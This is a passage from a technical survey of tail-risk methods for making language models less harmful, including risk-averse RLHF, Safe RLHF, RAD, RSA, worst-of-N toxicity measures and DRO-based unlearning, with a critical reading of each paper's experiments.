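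Another possibility is that risk-averse RLHF moved the policy further from the reference policy. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that more aggressive adjustments explain the higher perplexity. In their test of different settings, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 on IMDB-Gen raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, which fits this explanation. Both methods started with the same KL coefficient and aimed for the same KL divergence, but the risk-averse version measured the divergence only on the selected responses, so equal targets do not guarantee equal drift over all prompts. A direct test would weaken the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF until its perplexity also reached 47.4, then compare the scores on difficult prompts. If the two methods scored the same, the gain would come from stronger optimisation and not from the emphasis on the tail.

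### Difficult prompts and unlucky responses

Risk-averse RLHF samples one response per prompt and ranks the responses to all prompts together by return, so it trains on the pooled tail. A low return can mean that the prompt was difficult or that the policy happened to sample an unusually bad response. The ranking cannot distinguish these cases with only one response per prompt, and large differences in return between prompts can hide responses that were unusually bad for their prompt.

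In Jigsaw-Gen, the lowest returns in a batch can reflect toxic prompts rather than unusually bad responses. Toxic comments made up 30% of the training data, or about 38 prompts in a batch of 128. At $\alpha=0.2$, the algorithm keeps the 26 responses with the lowest returns. Suppose every reply to a toxic prompt has a return near −2.5, and replies to ordinary prompts usually have a return of +3, but one is an insult with a return of −1. The 26 lowest returns all belong to toxic prompts, so the algorithm discards the insult, even though it is the only response much worse than expected for its prompt. The algorithm would keep a more severe insult with a return of −4.

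The conference slides, *Risk Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, describe the target as "worst case prompts", which matches what the algorithm selects. The slides also call these prompts rare, but they were common in the training data. The risk levels, 0.4 for IMDB-Gen and 0.2 for Jigsaw-Gen, also cover a large share of ordinary outputs. In their 2026 paper on risk-conditioned fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues instead write the objective of risk-averse RLHF with a separate tail for each prompt. Under that objective, the insult would count as a failure however toxic the other prompts were.

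The evaluation also selects prompts by their own scores and then averages over the completions, so it measures performance on difficult prompts, not the CVaR of the model's outputs. The selected prompts are not always extreme, either. On RealToxicityPrompts-Gen, the cut-off of +5 is higher than every tested model's average completion score on the full test set. Occasional vicious replies to innocent prompts would not worsen a model's result, because those prompts are excluded.

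A mean also doesn't show how the improvement is distributed. The mean gain of 0.36 on Jigsaw-Gen could come from a gain of 0.36 on every completion, or from a gain of 0.4 on nine completions out of ten and none on the most toxic tenth. The percentage of completions above a fixed level of toxicity could show whether harmful text became rarer. The histograms that Chaudhary and colleagues present shift towards better scores, which makes a lower percentage plausible, but a shift in the bulk of a distribution is weak evidence about its most extreme thousandth.

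### Failures too rare for the batch

If one response in 10,000 is harmful, batches of 128 will contain a harmful response about once every 78 batches on average. The IMDB-Gen run had 194 iterations and the Jigsaw-Gen run had 288, so they would have produced about 2.5 and 3.7 harmful responses. The Jigsaw-Gen run used its target risk level only in the last 15 iterations, which would have had about a one in six chance of including one.

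Selecting the worst responses gives more weight to the rare failures that occur, but it does not make the policy produce more of them. A single failure contributes less than 1% of the update when training uses all 128 responses in a batch, and about 4%, five times as much, when it uses only the worst 26. The other 25 selected responses are still ordinary replies to difficult prompts. If the failure does not occur in a batch, the update contains no information about it.

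Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 would make the objective match the failure's frequency, but a batch would then need about 260,000 responses to fill the 26 places with such failures. A single update would require seven times as many responses as the whole Jigsaw-Gen run generated. Confirming that such a failure has become rarer would also require many responses.

Oversampling, which risk-averse RLHF left out, addresses this problem more directly. If developers could find prompts on which the failure occurs once in 100 responses, a batch of 128 such prompts would contain at least one failure about 72% of the time. In Greenberg and colleagues' driving simulation, oversampling sudden turns and emergency stops lowered the average return in training to the level of the worst 1% of normal episodes. A similar sampler for language models would have to learn which kinds of prompts produce rare failures,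 and it could start only after a few of those failures had been sampled.

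## Constraints on the tail of a harm score

Risk-averse RLHF ranks responses by a single score. If that score mixes helpfulness with safety, the worst tenth of a batch can consist mostly of unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones. Other methods score harm separately, as a "cost", and make the policy as helpful as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. Early versions limit the average cost, and more recent ones try to limit its tail.

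### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

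The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model $C$, which also learns from the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_s$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h)-C(x,y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(x,y_s)\big),$$

where $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two push the cost of harmful responses above zero and that of harmless ones below it, so zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also counts a response as safe exactly when its cost is zero or less.

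Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint that every response should have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The constant $d$ sets how far below zero the average cost must lie. They solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, a weight on harm that changes during training. The policy maximizes the average of $R-\lambda C$, while $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above its limit and falls when it is below. Suppose a harmful answer has reward 6 and cost 4, and a refusal has reward 1 and cost −4. At $\lambda=0.5$ the harmful answer scores 4 and the refusal 3, so training favors the harmful answer. If the average cost is then too high and $\lambda$ rises to 1, the scores become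 2 and 5, and training favors the refusal.

The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from the current model. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a dataset of human preferences with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. It reports that Safe RLHF shifted Alpaca's whole distribution of harm scores downwards on prompts designed to provoke harm.

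### How safe responses pay for harmful ones

A limit of zero on the average cost allows a policy that gives nine responses with cost −2 and one with cost 18. If the nine safe responses improve to −4, the tenth can rise to 36 within the same limit. Training also applies the same multiplier to every response's cost, so lowering a harmless response from −4 to −6 improves the training objective as much as lowering a harmful one from 6 to 4.

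Part of that credit is for differences a user would not notice. Under the Safe RLHF loss, a cost can be read as the log-odds that a response is harmful. A cost of −4 corresponds to a probability of 1.8% and a cost of −6 to 0.25%, so the lower score largely reflects the cost model's higher confidence that a harmless response is harmless.

A stricter limit leaves less room for such trades if costs have a minimum. If no response could have a cost below −12 and the average had to be −10 or lower, at most one response in six could have a cost of 0 or more, and at most one in twelve a cost of 12 or more. In this sense $d$ controls the probability of harm, as Dai and colleagues intended. But a learned cost model has no fixed minimum, and one harmful response in twelve is not rare.

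### A confidence bound on the same average

The average cost of a finished model is itself an estimate, and a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test to rule this out with a chosen probability. They divide the prompts into two sets, train a candidate model on one and test it on the other. If $\bar c$ is the average cost of $m$ test responses and $s$ their standard deviation, the candidate passes when

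$$\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\;\le\;\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of approving an unsafe model, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may keep the old model. To make a pass more likely, training uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the same constraint.

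With $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.05$, a candidate with an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 4 on 1,000 test responses passes, because the left-hand side is about −0.09. With the same average and standard deviation on only 100 responses, the left-hand side would be about +0.36, and the algorithm would reject the candidate for lack of evidence.

The guarantee still concerns expected cost. The formula includes the standard deviation only to allow for sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. A policy that gives nine responses with cost −2.2 for every one with cost 18 has an average cost of −0.18 and would usually pass a test on 10,000 responses.

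The test can also miss very rare harms that push the average cost over the limit. If one response in 10,000 had a cost of 20,000 and the rest had −1, the true average would be about +1. A test set of 1,000 responses would contain no bad responses 90% of the time, and the model would then pass with a sample standard deviation of zero. The t-test assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues justify this assumption for sufficiently large samples, but 1,000 responses are too few here. They also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which drops the assumption but requires known bounds on the cost.

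### Stochastic dominance

Another paper from the same laboratory, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), compares a policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses first-order stochastic dominance, which orders distributions without reducing them to one number. A policy improves on the reference in this sense if, for every level $c$, it is no more likely than the reference to produce a cost above $c$.

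We can also state this condition in terms of quantiles. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the harm score that a fraction $q$ of policy $\pi$'s responses do not exceed, so that $Q_\pi(0.5)$ is the median and $Q_\pi(0.9)$ is the threshold for the worst tenth. The condition holds if $Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ at every $q$. The policy's best response must be no worse than the reference's best, its median no worse than the reference's median, and so on up to the worst. The quantile functions of many pairs of distributions cross, so neither distribution improves on the other in this strict sense.

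RAD therefore adds up the quantile gaps in the policy's favor and requires their sum to reach a threshold $\kappa$:

$$G(\pi)=\int_0^1\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

Quantiles at which the policy is worse than the reference count as zero, so a policy can satisfy the requirement even when its worst cost rises. Suppose each policy has five equally likely costs. The reference policy's costs are all 2, and the tuned policy's are −3 four times and 10 once. The first four quantiles each improve by 5, so the sum is $4\times5/5=4$, and the tuned policy satisfies a requirement of $\kappa=4$ although its worst cost is 10 rather than 2.

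The average cost in this example falls by only 2.4, from 2 to −0.4. The missing 1.6 is the reverse gap, the sum of the quantile gaps in the reference's favor, which is $8/5$ here. In general,

$$\text{fall in average cost}=G(\pi)-\text{reverse gap}.$$

Without weights, RAD's constraint is looser than the matching limit on the average. Any policy that lowers the average by $\kappa$ satisfies it, but so do some policies that lower the average by less. Safe RLHF with a limit of −2 would have rejected the policy in the example.

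Chittepu and colleagues state that if the reverse gap is zero, so that the policy is nowhere worse than the reference, the average must fall by at least $\kappa$. They say that the reverse gap usually shrinks during training and approaches zero near convergence. The constraint doesn't enforce this, though, and they report only the difference between the two gaps, so the size of the reverse gap in the trained models is unknown. A second constraint limiting the reverse gap would enforce dominance up to a tolerance.

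Even under full dominance, costs could rise on some prompts, because RAD pools the costs of all prompts before it compares quantiles. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 5 on questions about weapons and −5 on equally common questions about medicine. A policy that swaps these two costs has the same pooled distribution, but all its answers about medicine are harmful.

One practical advantage of comparing against a reference, as RAD does, is that the cost model's zero point cancels out. The cost model in the high-confidence method has no classification terms, so its zero point is arbitrary, like that of the group rewards in MaxMin-RLHF, and can affect whether a model meets the limit.

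### Weights on the quantiles

To concentrate on the tail, RAD multiplies each quantile gap by a weight $w(q)$, with weights that average to 1. The corresponding risk measure is

$$\rho_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_\pi(q)\,dq.$$

If the weights never decrease as costs get worse, this is a spectral risk measure, which economists use to express different degrees of caution. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$-fraction and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. Other weights rise gradually, such as $2q$ (linear), $3q^2$ (power), and a weight proportional to $e^{3q}$ (exponential). VaR isn't a spectral measure because it puts all the weight on one quantile, but RAD can approximate it with a narrow bell curve around that quantile.

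As before, the fall in $\rho_w$ equals the weighted gap minus the weighted reverse gap. In the five-cost example, CVaR weights at $\alpha=0.2$ count only the worst fifth, where the gap is zero, so the policy fails any positive requirement. But the same compensation can happen inside a larger tail. At $\alpha=0.4$ the tail contains one cost of −3 and the cost of 10. The weighted gap is 2.5, which meets a requirement of 2.5 even though CVaR has risen from 2 to 3.5.

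### How RAD computes a gradient

RAD estimates the quantiles from the harm scores of the responses in a batch. It treats the sum of gaps as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to move one set of points onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the points are the two policies' quantiles, and a pairing is penalized only if the tuned policy's quantile is below the reference's. The exact solution can jump when a quantile moves slightly, so the algorithm adds a small smoothing term and solves the smoothed problem with Sinkhorn iterations, which repeatedly rescale a matrix of pairings until its rows and columns have the right sums. The solution gives, for each quantile $q_i$, the amount $g_i$ by which the total gap would grow if that quantile fell a little.

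The policy then receives a modified reward for each response:

$$\tilde r(x,y)+\lambda\sum_i w_i\,g_i\,\mathbf 1\{C(x,y)\le q_i\},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward minus the response's share of the KL penalty, and $\lambda$ rises as long as the gap is below $\kappa$. A response earns credit from every quantile that its cost does not exceed, so the least harmful responses collect the most.

In the five-cost example with equal weights, lowering the worst cost from 10 to 9 would leave the gap at 4, so the worst quantile contributes nothing. Training still makes the response with cost 10 less likely, because responses with cost −3 earn credit from the other four quantiles while that response earns none. This probably explains why reverse gaps tend to fade. With CVaR weights at $\alpha=0.2$, this indirect effect disappears because only the worst quantile counts. That quantile is already worse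 than the reference's, so its $g_i$ is zero apart from the smoothing, and increasing $\lambda$ doesn't help because it only scales $g_i$.

The exact gradient of a quantile also involves dividing by the density of costs around it. This density is hard to estimate, and Chittepu and colleagues omit the division. Costs are usually sparse in the tail, so dividing by the density would make the gradient larger there. RAD as implemented therefore emphasizes the extreme tail less, relative to the other quantiles, than its stated objective would.

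### What the RAD experiments found

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on examples of instructions and answers, and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails. They set $\kappa=10$ for RAD and a limit of −10 on the average cost for Safe RLHF, because the fine-tuned model's average cost was close to zero. They used $\alpha=0.1$ for CVaR and trained each version with three random seeds.

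They tested the models on BeaverTails prompts held out from training and on *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing automated attacks on language models and defenses against them. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models gave the less harmful response. The table shows means and standard deviations over the seeds, in percent. The weight on the worst tenth is calculated from the formulas and settings in the RAD paper. Wang weights, which come from insurance, also rise gradually.

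| Method | Weight on worst tenth | Safe responses, BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 55 ± 0 | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | – | 93 ± 0 | – | – | – |
| RAD, uniform | 10 | 92 ± 5 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 22.2 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| RAD, Wang | 14 | 96 ± 0 | 24.7 ± 1.7 | 49.7 | 25.5 ± 8.1 |
| RAD, linear | 19 | 94 ± 3 | 34.2 ± 2.8 | 37.0 | 28.9 ± 13.4 |
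| RAD, power | 27 | 96 ± 1 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 48.9 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |
| RAD, exponential | 27 | 96 ± 1 | 28.0 ± 6.1 | 52.2 | 19.9 ± 2.2 |
| RAD, VaR | 41 | 88 ± 10 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 28.6 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| RAD, CVaR | 100 | 97 ± 0 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 46.5 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |

With CVaR weights, 3% of RAD's responses were unsafe, against 7% for Safe RLHF. Two of RAD's seven versions, those with uniform and VaR weights, did worse than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD's models consistently gave more safe responses than the baselines. RAD and Safe RLHF use different reinforcement learning algorithms, so a difference between them need not come from the treatment of the tail. The uniform version uses RAD's algorithm without emphasizing the tail, and 8% of its responses were unsafe. The extra weight on the tail is therefore the most likely source of the improvement, although with three seeds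 and a standard deviation of 5 points, one poor run could account for most of the difference.

The costs themselves, which the paper reports in arbitrary units, provide more direct evidence. The CVaR version's average cost was 12.5 ± 2.8 higher than Safe RLHF's, but its average within the worst tenth was 56.6 ± 10.4 lower, which is the trade a tail objective ought to make. The CVaR version lowered the tail average by about 140 from its level before reinforcement learning, which implies that Safe RLHF lowered it by about 83.

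All these figures come from the cost model that supplied the training signal, so they share its errors. A lower tail average also does not mean that the most severe responses became milder, because when only 3% of responses are unsafe, about 70% of the worst 10% are responses that the cost model already scores as safe.

On HarmBench, which used a different judge and unfamiliar prompts, the CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%. This 3.7-point margin is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. The power and exponential weights did better, with margins of 9.7 and 8.1 points, and the power version's results varied little between seeds. Uniform and Wang weights lost slightly more often than they won. Safe RLHF itself had beaten the untuned model by 68.1% to 11.5%, so most of the improvement on these prompts did not require a tail objective. The judge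 only picked the less harmful of two responses, and a model can win such comparisons by improving answers that were only mildly harmful.

By the reward model's scores, the versions with CVaR, VaR and linear weights were less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Power and exponential weights gave 96% safe responses without losing helpfulness, which is a better tradeoff in this experiment than CVaR's 97%.

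Related methods give developers other ways to make this choice. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users specify the improvement they want at particular quantiles, for one reward or several at once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

### Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment

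RAD measures harm once per response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, assess risk at every token instead. They use a nested risk measure, which works backwards from the end of a response. The value of choosing token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$ is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=C(s_t,a_t)+\Phi\big(V(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of the continuation and $\Phi$ is a risk measure such as CVaR. An ordinary calculation would have an average in place of $\Phi$.

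Applying a risk measure at each token is more cautious than applying it once to the whole response. Suppose a response has two tokens, each of which independently adds a harm of 1 with probability ½. The total harm averages 1, and its CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is 1.5. The nested version takes the worst half at each token separately, which gives a total of 2, as if both tokens were certain to cause harm. Zhang and colleagues accept this extra caution because the recursion lets the policy choose each token from the text so far. With a risk measure on the whole response, the policy must generally also track the harm already incurred.

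The training procedure comes from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (SACPO, 2024), which does not use a risk measure. SACPO first tunes the model for helpfulness with a method such as DPO, then tunes the result for safety, with the helpful model as the new reference policy. This works because the ideal policy for a combined objective is the reference policy with its probabilities multiplied by one exponential factor for reward and another for safety. Applying the factors one at a time, in either order, gives the same policy as applying them together. The developer does not need a separate cost model or a multiplier that changes during training.

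Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA) keeps these two steps and adds a term to the loss. In the safety step, with $\pi_r$ for the helpful model, the loss on a pair with safer response $y_w$ and more harmful response $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(u-\gamma\beta\,\big[D(x,y_l)-D(x,y_w)\big]\Big),\qquad D(x,y)=\sum_t\Phi_{z\sim\pi_r}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(z|s_t)}{\pi(z|s_t)}\right].$$

Here $u$ is the ordinary DPO margin, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term, and $z$ ranges over the possible next tokens. If $\Phi$ were an average, $D$ would be the KL divergence between the two models, summed over the tokens of the response. With CVaR, $D$ depends on the tail of the log-ratios. Like the rest of the DPO loss, the risk measure therefore depends on how far the policy drifts from the helpful model, not on how harmful a response is. If the probabilities are the same, a pair whose rejected response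 is mildly rude has the same loss as one whose rejected response explains how to build a bomb. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, used such a term with a single set of preferences.

Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA significantly suppresses rare but severe harms. They tuned Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 preference pairs and compared the result with SACPO and the published Safe RLHF models. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts from the Safe RLHF study. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored the responses. The table gives Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. For SACPO and RSA, it shows the setting with the highest harmlessness rating. The "averaged" versions blend the parameters of the helpful model with those of a very cautious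 one.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 1000 | 1000 |
| Safe RLHF, third round | 1047 | 1243 |
| SACPO, two steps | 1243 | 1394 |
| RSA, two steps | 1182 | 1404 |
| SACPO, averaged | 1190 | 1471 |
| RSA, averaged | 1306 | 1443 |

RSA beat Safe RLHF by a wide margin on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but so did SACPO, which has no risk measure. SACPO had the highest harmlessness rating, 28 points above RSA, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. RSA's averaged version was clearly more helpful. On this evidence, the risk term helped the model stay useful as it became safer, but did not make it safer than the risk-neutral method did. This is consistent with a term that limits drift.

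Another test used R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of multi-turn interactions and decides whether they are unsafe. The models were trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On records that contained injection attacks, the one trained using RSA with CVaR recognised 81% of the unsafe cases and correctly cleared 49% of the safe ones, while the one trained using SACPO recognised 83% and cleared 23%. Fewer false alarms are useful in a monitor, but R-Judge does not measure how often a model produces unsafe output itself.

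The most relevant evidence for the claim about rare harms is a set of plots of harmlessness scores in eight categories, such as crime, insults and privacy. RSA's scores varied less than the other methods' scores. But the 83 prompts average about ten per category, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses would most likely not appear in the plots for any model.

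## Worst-case losses for toxic and harmful completions

CVaR averages over the worst outcomes, so a mild response in the tail can still offset a terrible one. With a maximum, only the worst member of a set affects the loss. How much this helps depends on what the set contains. Researchers have taken the maximum over repeated samples from a model, groups of data, passages that a model should forget, and deliberate changes to a prompt or to the model's internal state.

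### The worst of 25 continuations

A model that responds safely to a prompt once may fail when it responds to the same prompt again. *RealToxicityPrompts* measures this with expected maximum toxicity. The model writes 25 continuations $y_1,\dots,y_{25}$ of each prompt $x$ in a set $P$, and the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, gives each one a score $t$ between 0 and 1. The measure takes the highest score for each prompt and averages over prompts:

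$$\mathrm{EMT}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\;\max_{1\le i\le 25} t(y_i).$$

The study also reports the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Repeated sampling makes this share much larger than the failure rate of a single continuation. If each continuation independently has a 1% chance of being toxic, all 25 are harmless with probability $0.99^{25}\approx0.78$, so 22% of prompts produce at least one toxic continuation. With a 0.1% chance, the share is 2.5%, and with a 10% chance, it is 93%.

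GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and its expected maximum toxicity on them was 0.51. If all these prompts were equally risky, each continuation would have a 2.6% chance of being toxic. The true average rate must be at least that high, because some prompts are riskier than others, and additional toxic continuations of the same prompt don't raise the 48% figure.

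Scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. This affects one of the study's own comparisons. Further pretraining on non-toxic text lowered the 48% to 23%, while PPLM, which steers the model's internal representations as it generates text, lowered it to 17%. But the researchers sampled only ten continuations per prompt with PPLM because it was so slow. If all prompts were equally risky, 17% over ten continuations would become 37% over 25, which is worse than the 23% from further pretraining.

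Later evaluations also measured the worst of several completions, but with different settings. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark, takes the worst of ten completions of up to 512 tokens, whereas the original study used continuations of up to 20 tokens. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model, examined batches of 25 continuations and found that even prompts with low toxicity were very likely to produce at least one continuation that most reviewers would consider toxic. It adds that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications. All three papers use the worst of several samples to evaluate models, not to train them.

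### Training for the worst of several samples

Expected maximum toxicity is close to a per-prompt CVaR. The expected worst score among $N$ independent responses to a prompt weights quantile $q$ of the harm score by $Nq^{N-1}$, so with 25 responses, 64% of the weight falls on the worst 4%. RAD's power weights, $3q^2$, are the case $N=3$, so training with them targets the expected worst of three responses, although RAD draws these from the responses to all prompts together.

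*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) trains a model to improve the worst of several responses to the same prompt, because an attacker can sample repeatedly and keep the most harmful answer. It measures success by a worst-of-$N$ win rate, which is how often the worst of $N$ responses from the tuned policy is better than the worst of $N$ from the reference policy on the same prompt.

They prove that the policy with the best trade-off between this win rate and the KL penalty also solves an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. Their practical method has three steps:

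1. For each training prompt, the reference policy writes 100 responses. The calibrated reward $u$ of a new response is the fraction of these that it beats, with ties counting half.
2. The algorithm replaces $u$ with $-e^{-10u}$.
3. PPO tunes the policy on the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty.

The transformation concentrates the incentive on improving the worst responses. Raising a response from the bottom of the ranking to the tenth percentile gains 0.63, while raising one from the median to the top gains 0.007. In simulations for $N=4$, the exponent of −10 came close to the best transformation the researchers could compute.

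In tests on Anthropic's harmlessness data with PaLM-2 S, a Google model, the method achieved worst-of-$N$ win rates up to 5% higher than the best earlier method. The judge was a larger PaLM-2 model that matched human preferences about harmlessness 77% of the time. A win means the tuned policy's worst response was judged better than the reference policy's, but both could still be harmful.

Calibration also discards severity. The worst of 100 answers to a cooking question gets the same reward as the worst of 100 answers to a question about explosives, even if the cooking answer is only curt. Nor can calibration distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-hundred failure, because any response worse than all 100 reference responses gets a calibrated reward of 0.

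### Comments that toxicity classifiers misjudge

These measures are only as reliable as the classifier or reward model behind them. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports an in-house check of 100 texts by GPT-2, in which human judgments agreed with the Perspective API on 80%, compared with 88% for text from the web. The paper also cites evidence that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of comments that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of comments in African American English. One cause is that the classifiers rely too much on individual words.

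Sagawa and colleagues' model had a similar problem in their language task, where it treated negation words as a sign of contradiction. To apply the same remedy here, group DRO, the developer divides comments into four groups by whether they are toxic and whether they mention an identity, then trains the classifier on the worst group. CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, has labels for both toxicity and identity mentions.

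Suppose that harmless comments mentioning an identity make up 4% of the data, and that a classifier judges 60% of them and 95% of all other comments correctly. Its average accuracy is 93.6%. If worst-group training raised accuracy on the first group from 60% to 80% and lowered it on the other comments by one percentage point, the classifier would make half as many errors on the first group, and its average accuracy would fall only slightly, to 93.4%.

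Simple rebalancing, which samples all four groups equally often, may work just as well. It removes the statistical link between identity words and toxicity that makes the shortcut useful to the classifier. As in Ramesh and colleagues' artificial experiments, an adversary should have a clear advantage only if one group is also harder to learn. With toxicity labels, though, part of the difficulty comes from the annotators, who often disagree and whose identities influence what they consider hateful. An adversary can't distinguish comments that are hard to classify from comments with unreliable labels.

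A biased classifier can also misdirect a language model's training. Suppose that in a batch of 100 responses, four are abusive and score 0.9, ten are harmless mentions of gay people that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.8, and the rest score near zero. At α = 0.1, the tail contains the four abusive responses and six of the harmless ones. Training would then teach the model to avoid both abuse and mentions of gay people.

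### Passages that a model is slow to forget

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The developer supplies a forget set of text to remove and a retain set of text that the model should still predict well. Some passages disappear from the model much faster than others. If the developer stops early, the slower ones remain, but further unlearning damages the model's general abilities.

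Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, apply DRO to the forget set. Their method works with several existing losses, including negative preference optimization (NPO):

$$\ell(x,y)=-\frac{2}{a}\log\sigma\!\left(-a\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right).$$

The reference policy here is the model before unlearning, and $a$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as a passage becomes less probable than it was at the start. An adversary can shift weight towards passages with a high loss, and a KL penalty keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. The best weights for the adversary have a closed form, where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty:

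$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\beta}}.$$

Take $a=0.1$, and suppose that unlearning has lowered the log-probability of one passage by 50 and of a second by only 10. Their NPO losses are 0.13 and 6.27. With $\beta=2$, the second passage gets about 21 times as much weight as the first. A very large $\beta$ makes all the weights equal, and a very small one puts all the weight on the passage with the highest loss. In tests, $\beta$ values of 2 and 5 gave the most reliable results.

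A simpler version, BalDRO-G, trains only on the half of each batch with the highest losses. Shao and colleagues describe it as an approximation to group DRO, but it uses no predefined groups. Averaging the losses in the worst half of a batch gives the batch's CVaR at α = 0.5.

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can learn about them only from fine-tuning. The table shows results for forgetting 1% of the data with two base losses, NPO and a simplified version, SimNPO. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one that was never trained on the forgotten text. The membership score measures how well an attacker can use the model's loss to distinguish forgotten text from text the model was never trained on. A score of 1 means the forgotten text is still recognizable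 as training data, and 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance.

| Model | Forget quality | General utility | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.766 | 0.578 | 0.468 |
| NPO with BalDRO-G | 0.919 | 0.613 | 0.463 |
| NPO with exponential weights | 0.990 | 0.582 | 0.348 |
| SimNPO | 0.405 | 0.564 | 0.493 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO-G | 0.579 | 0.565 | 0.247 |
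| SimNPO with exponential weights | 0.579 | 0.592 | 0.177 |

Reweighting improved forget quality in every case without lowering utility, but the membership scores are less encouraging. A score far below 0.5 means that the forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than text it never saw, although Shao and colleagues interpret lower scores as stronger forgetting. An attacker who knows this can reverse the test and identify the forgotten passages by their unusually high loss. SimNPO alone had an almost ideal score, and both versions of BalDRO moved it far from 0.5.

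The improvements were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark of real news and books. For news, the verbatim memory score fell from 0.43 with NPO to 0.38 with BalDRO-G and 0.39 with the exponential weights, while a model that was never trained on the articles scored 0.20. These scores are averages over the forget set, so they don't show how much the model can still reproduce of the passage that was hardest to remove.

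None of the forgotten text was dangerous. If a forget set contained passages about weapons, BalDRO could give more weight to the one that was hardest to unlearn, but the weight would depend on how little that passage's probability had fallen, not on how dangerous it was. BalDRO could not give any weight to dangerous knowledge that the developer had left out of the set.

### Searching for failures that sampling misses

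Every reweighting method, including risk-averse RLHF, can only stress failures that are already in the dataset or batch. Adversarial training searches for new ones. For each training example, an adversary looks for a change $\delta$ within a permitted set $\Delta$ that makes the model behave as badly as possible, and the model then learns to behave well despite the change:

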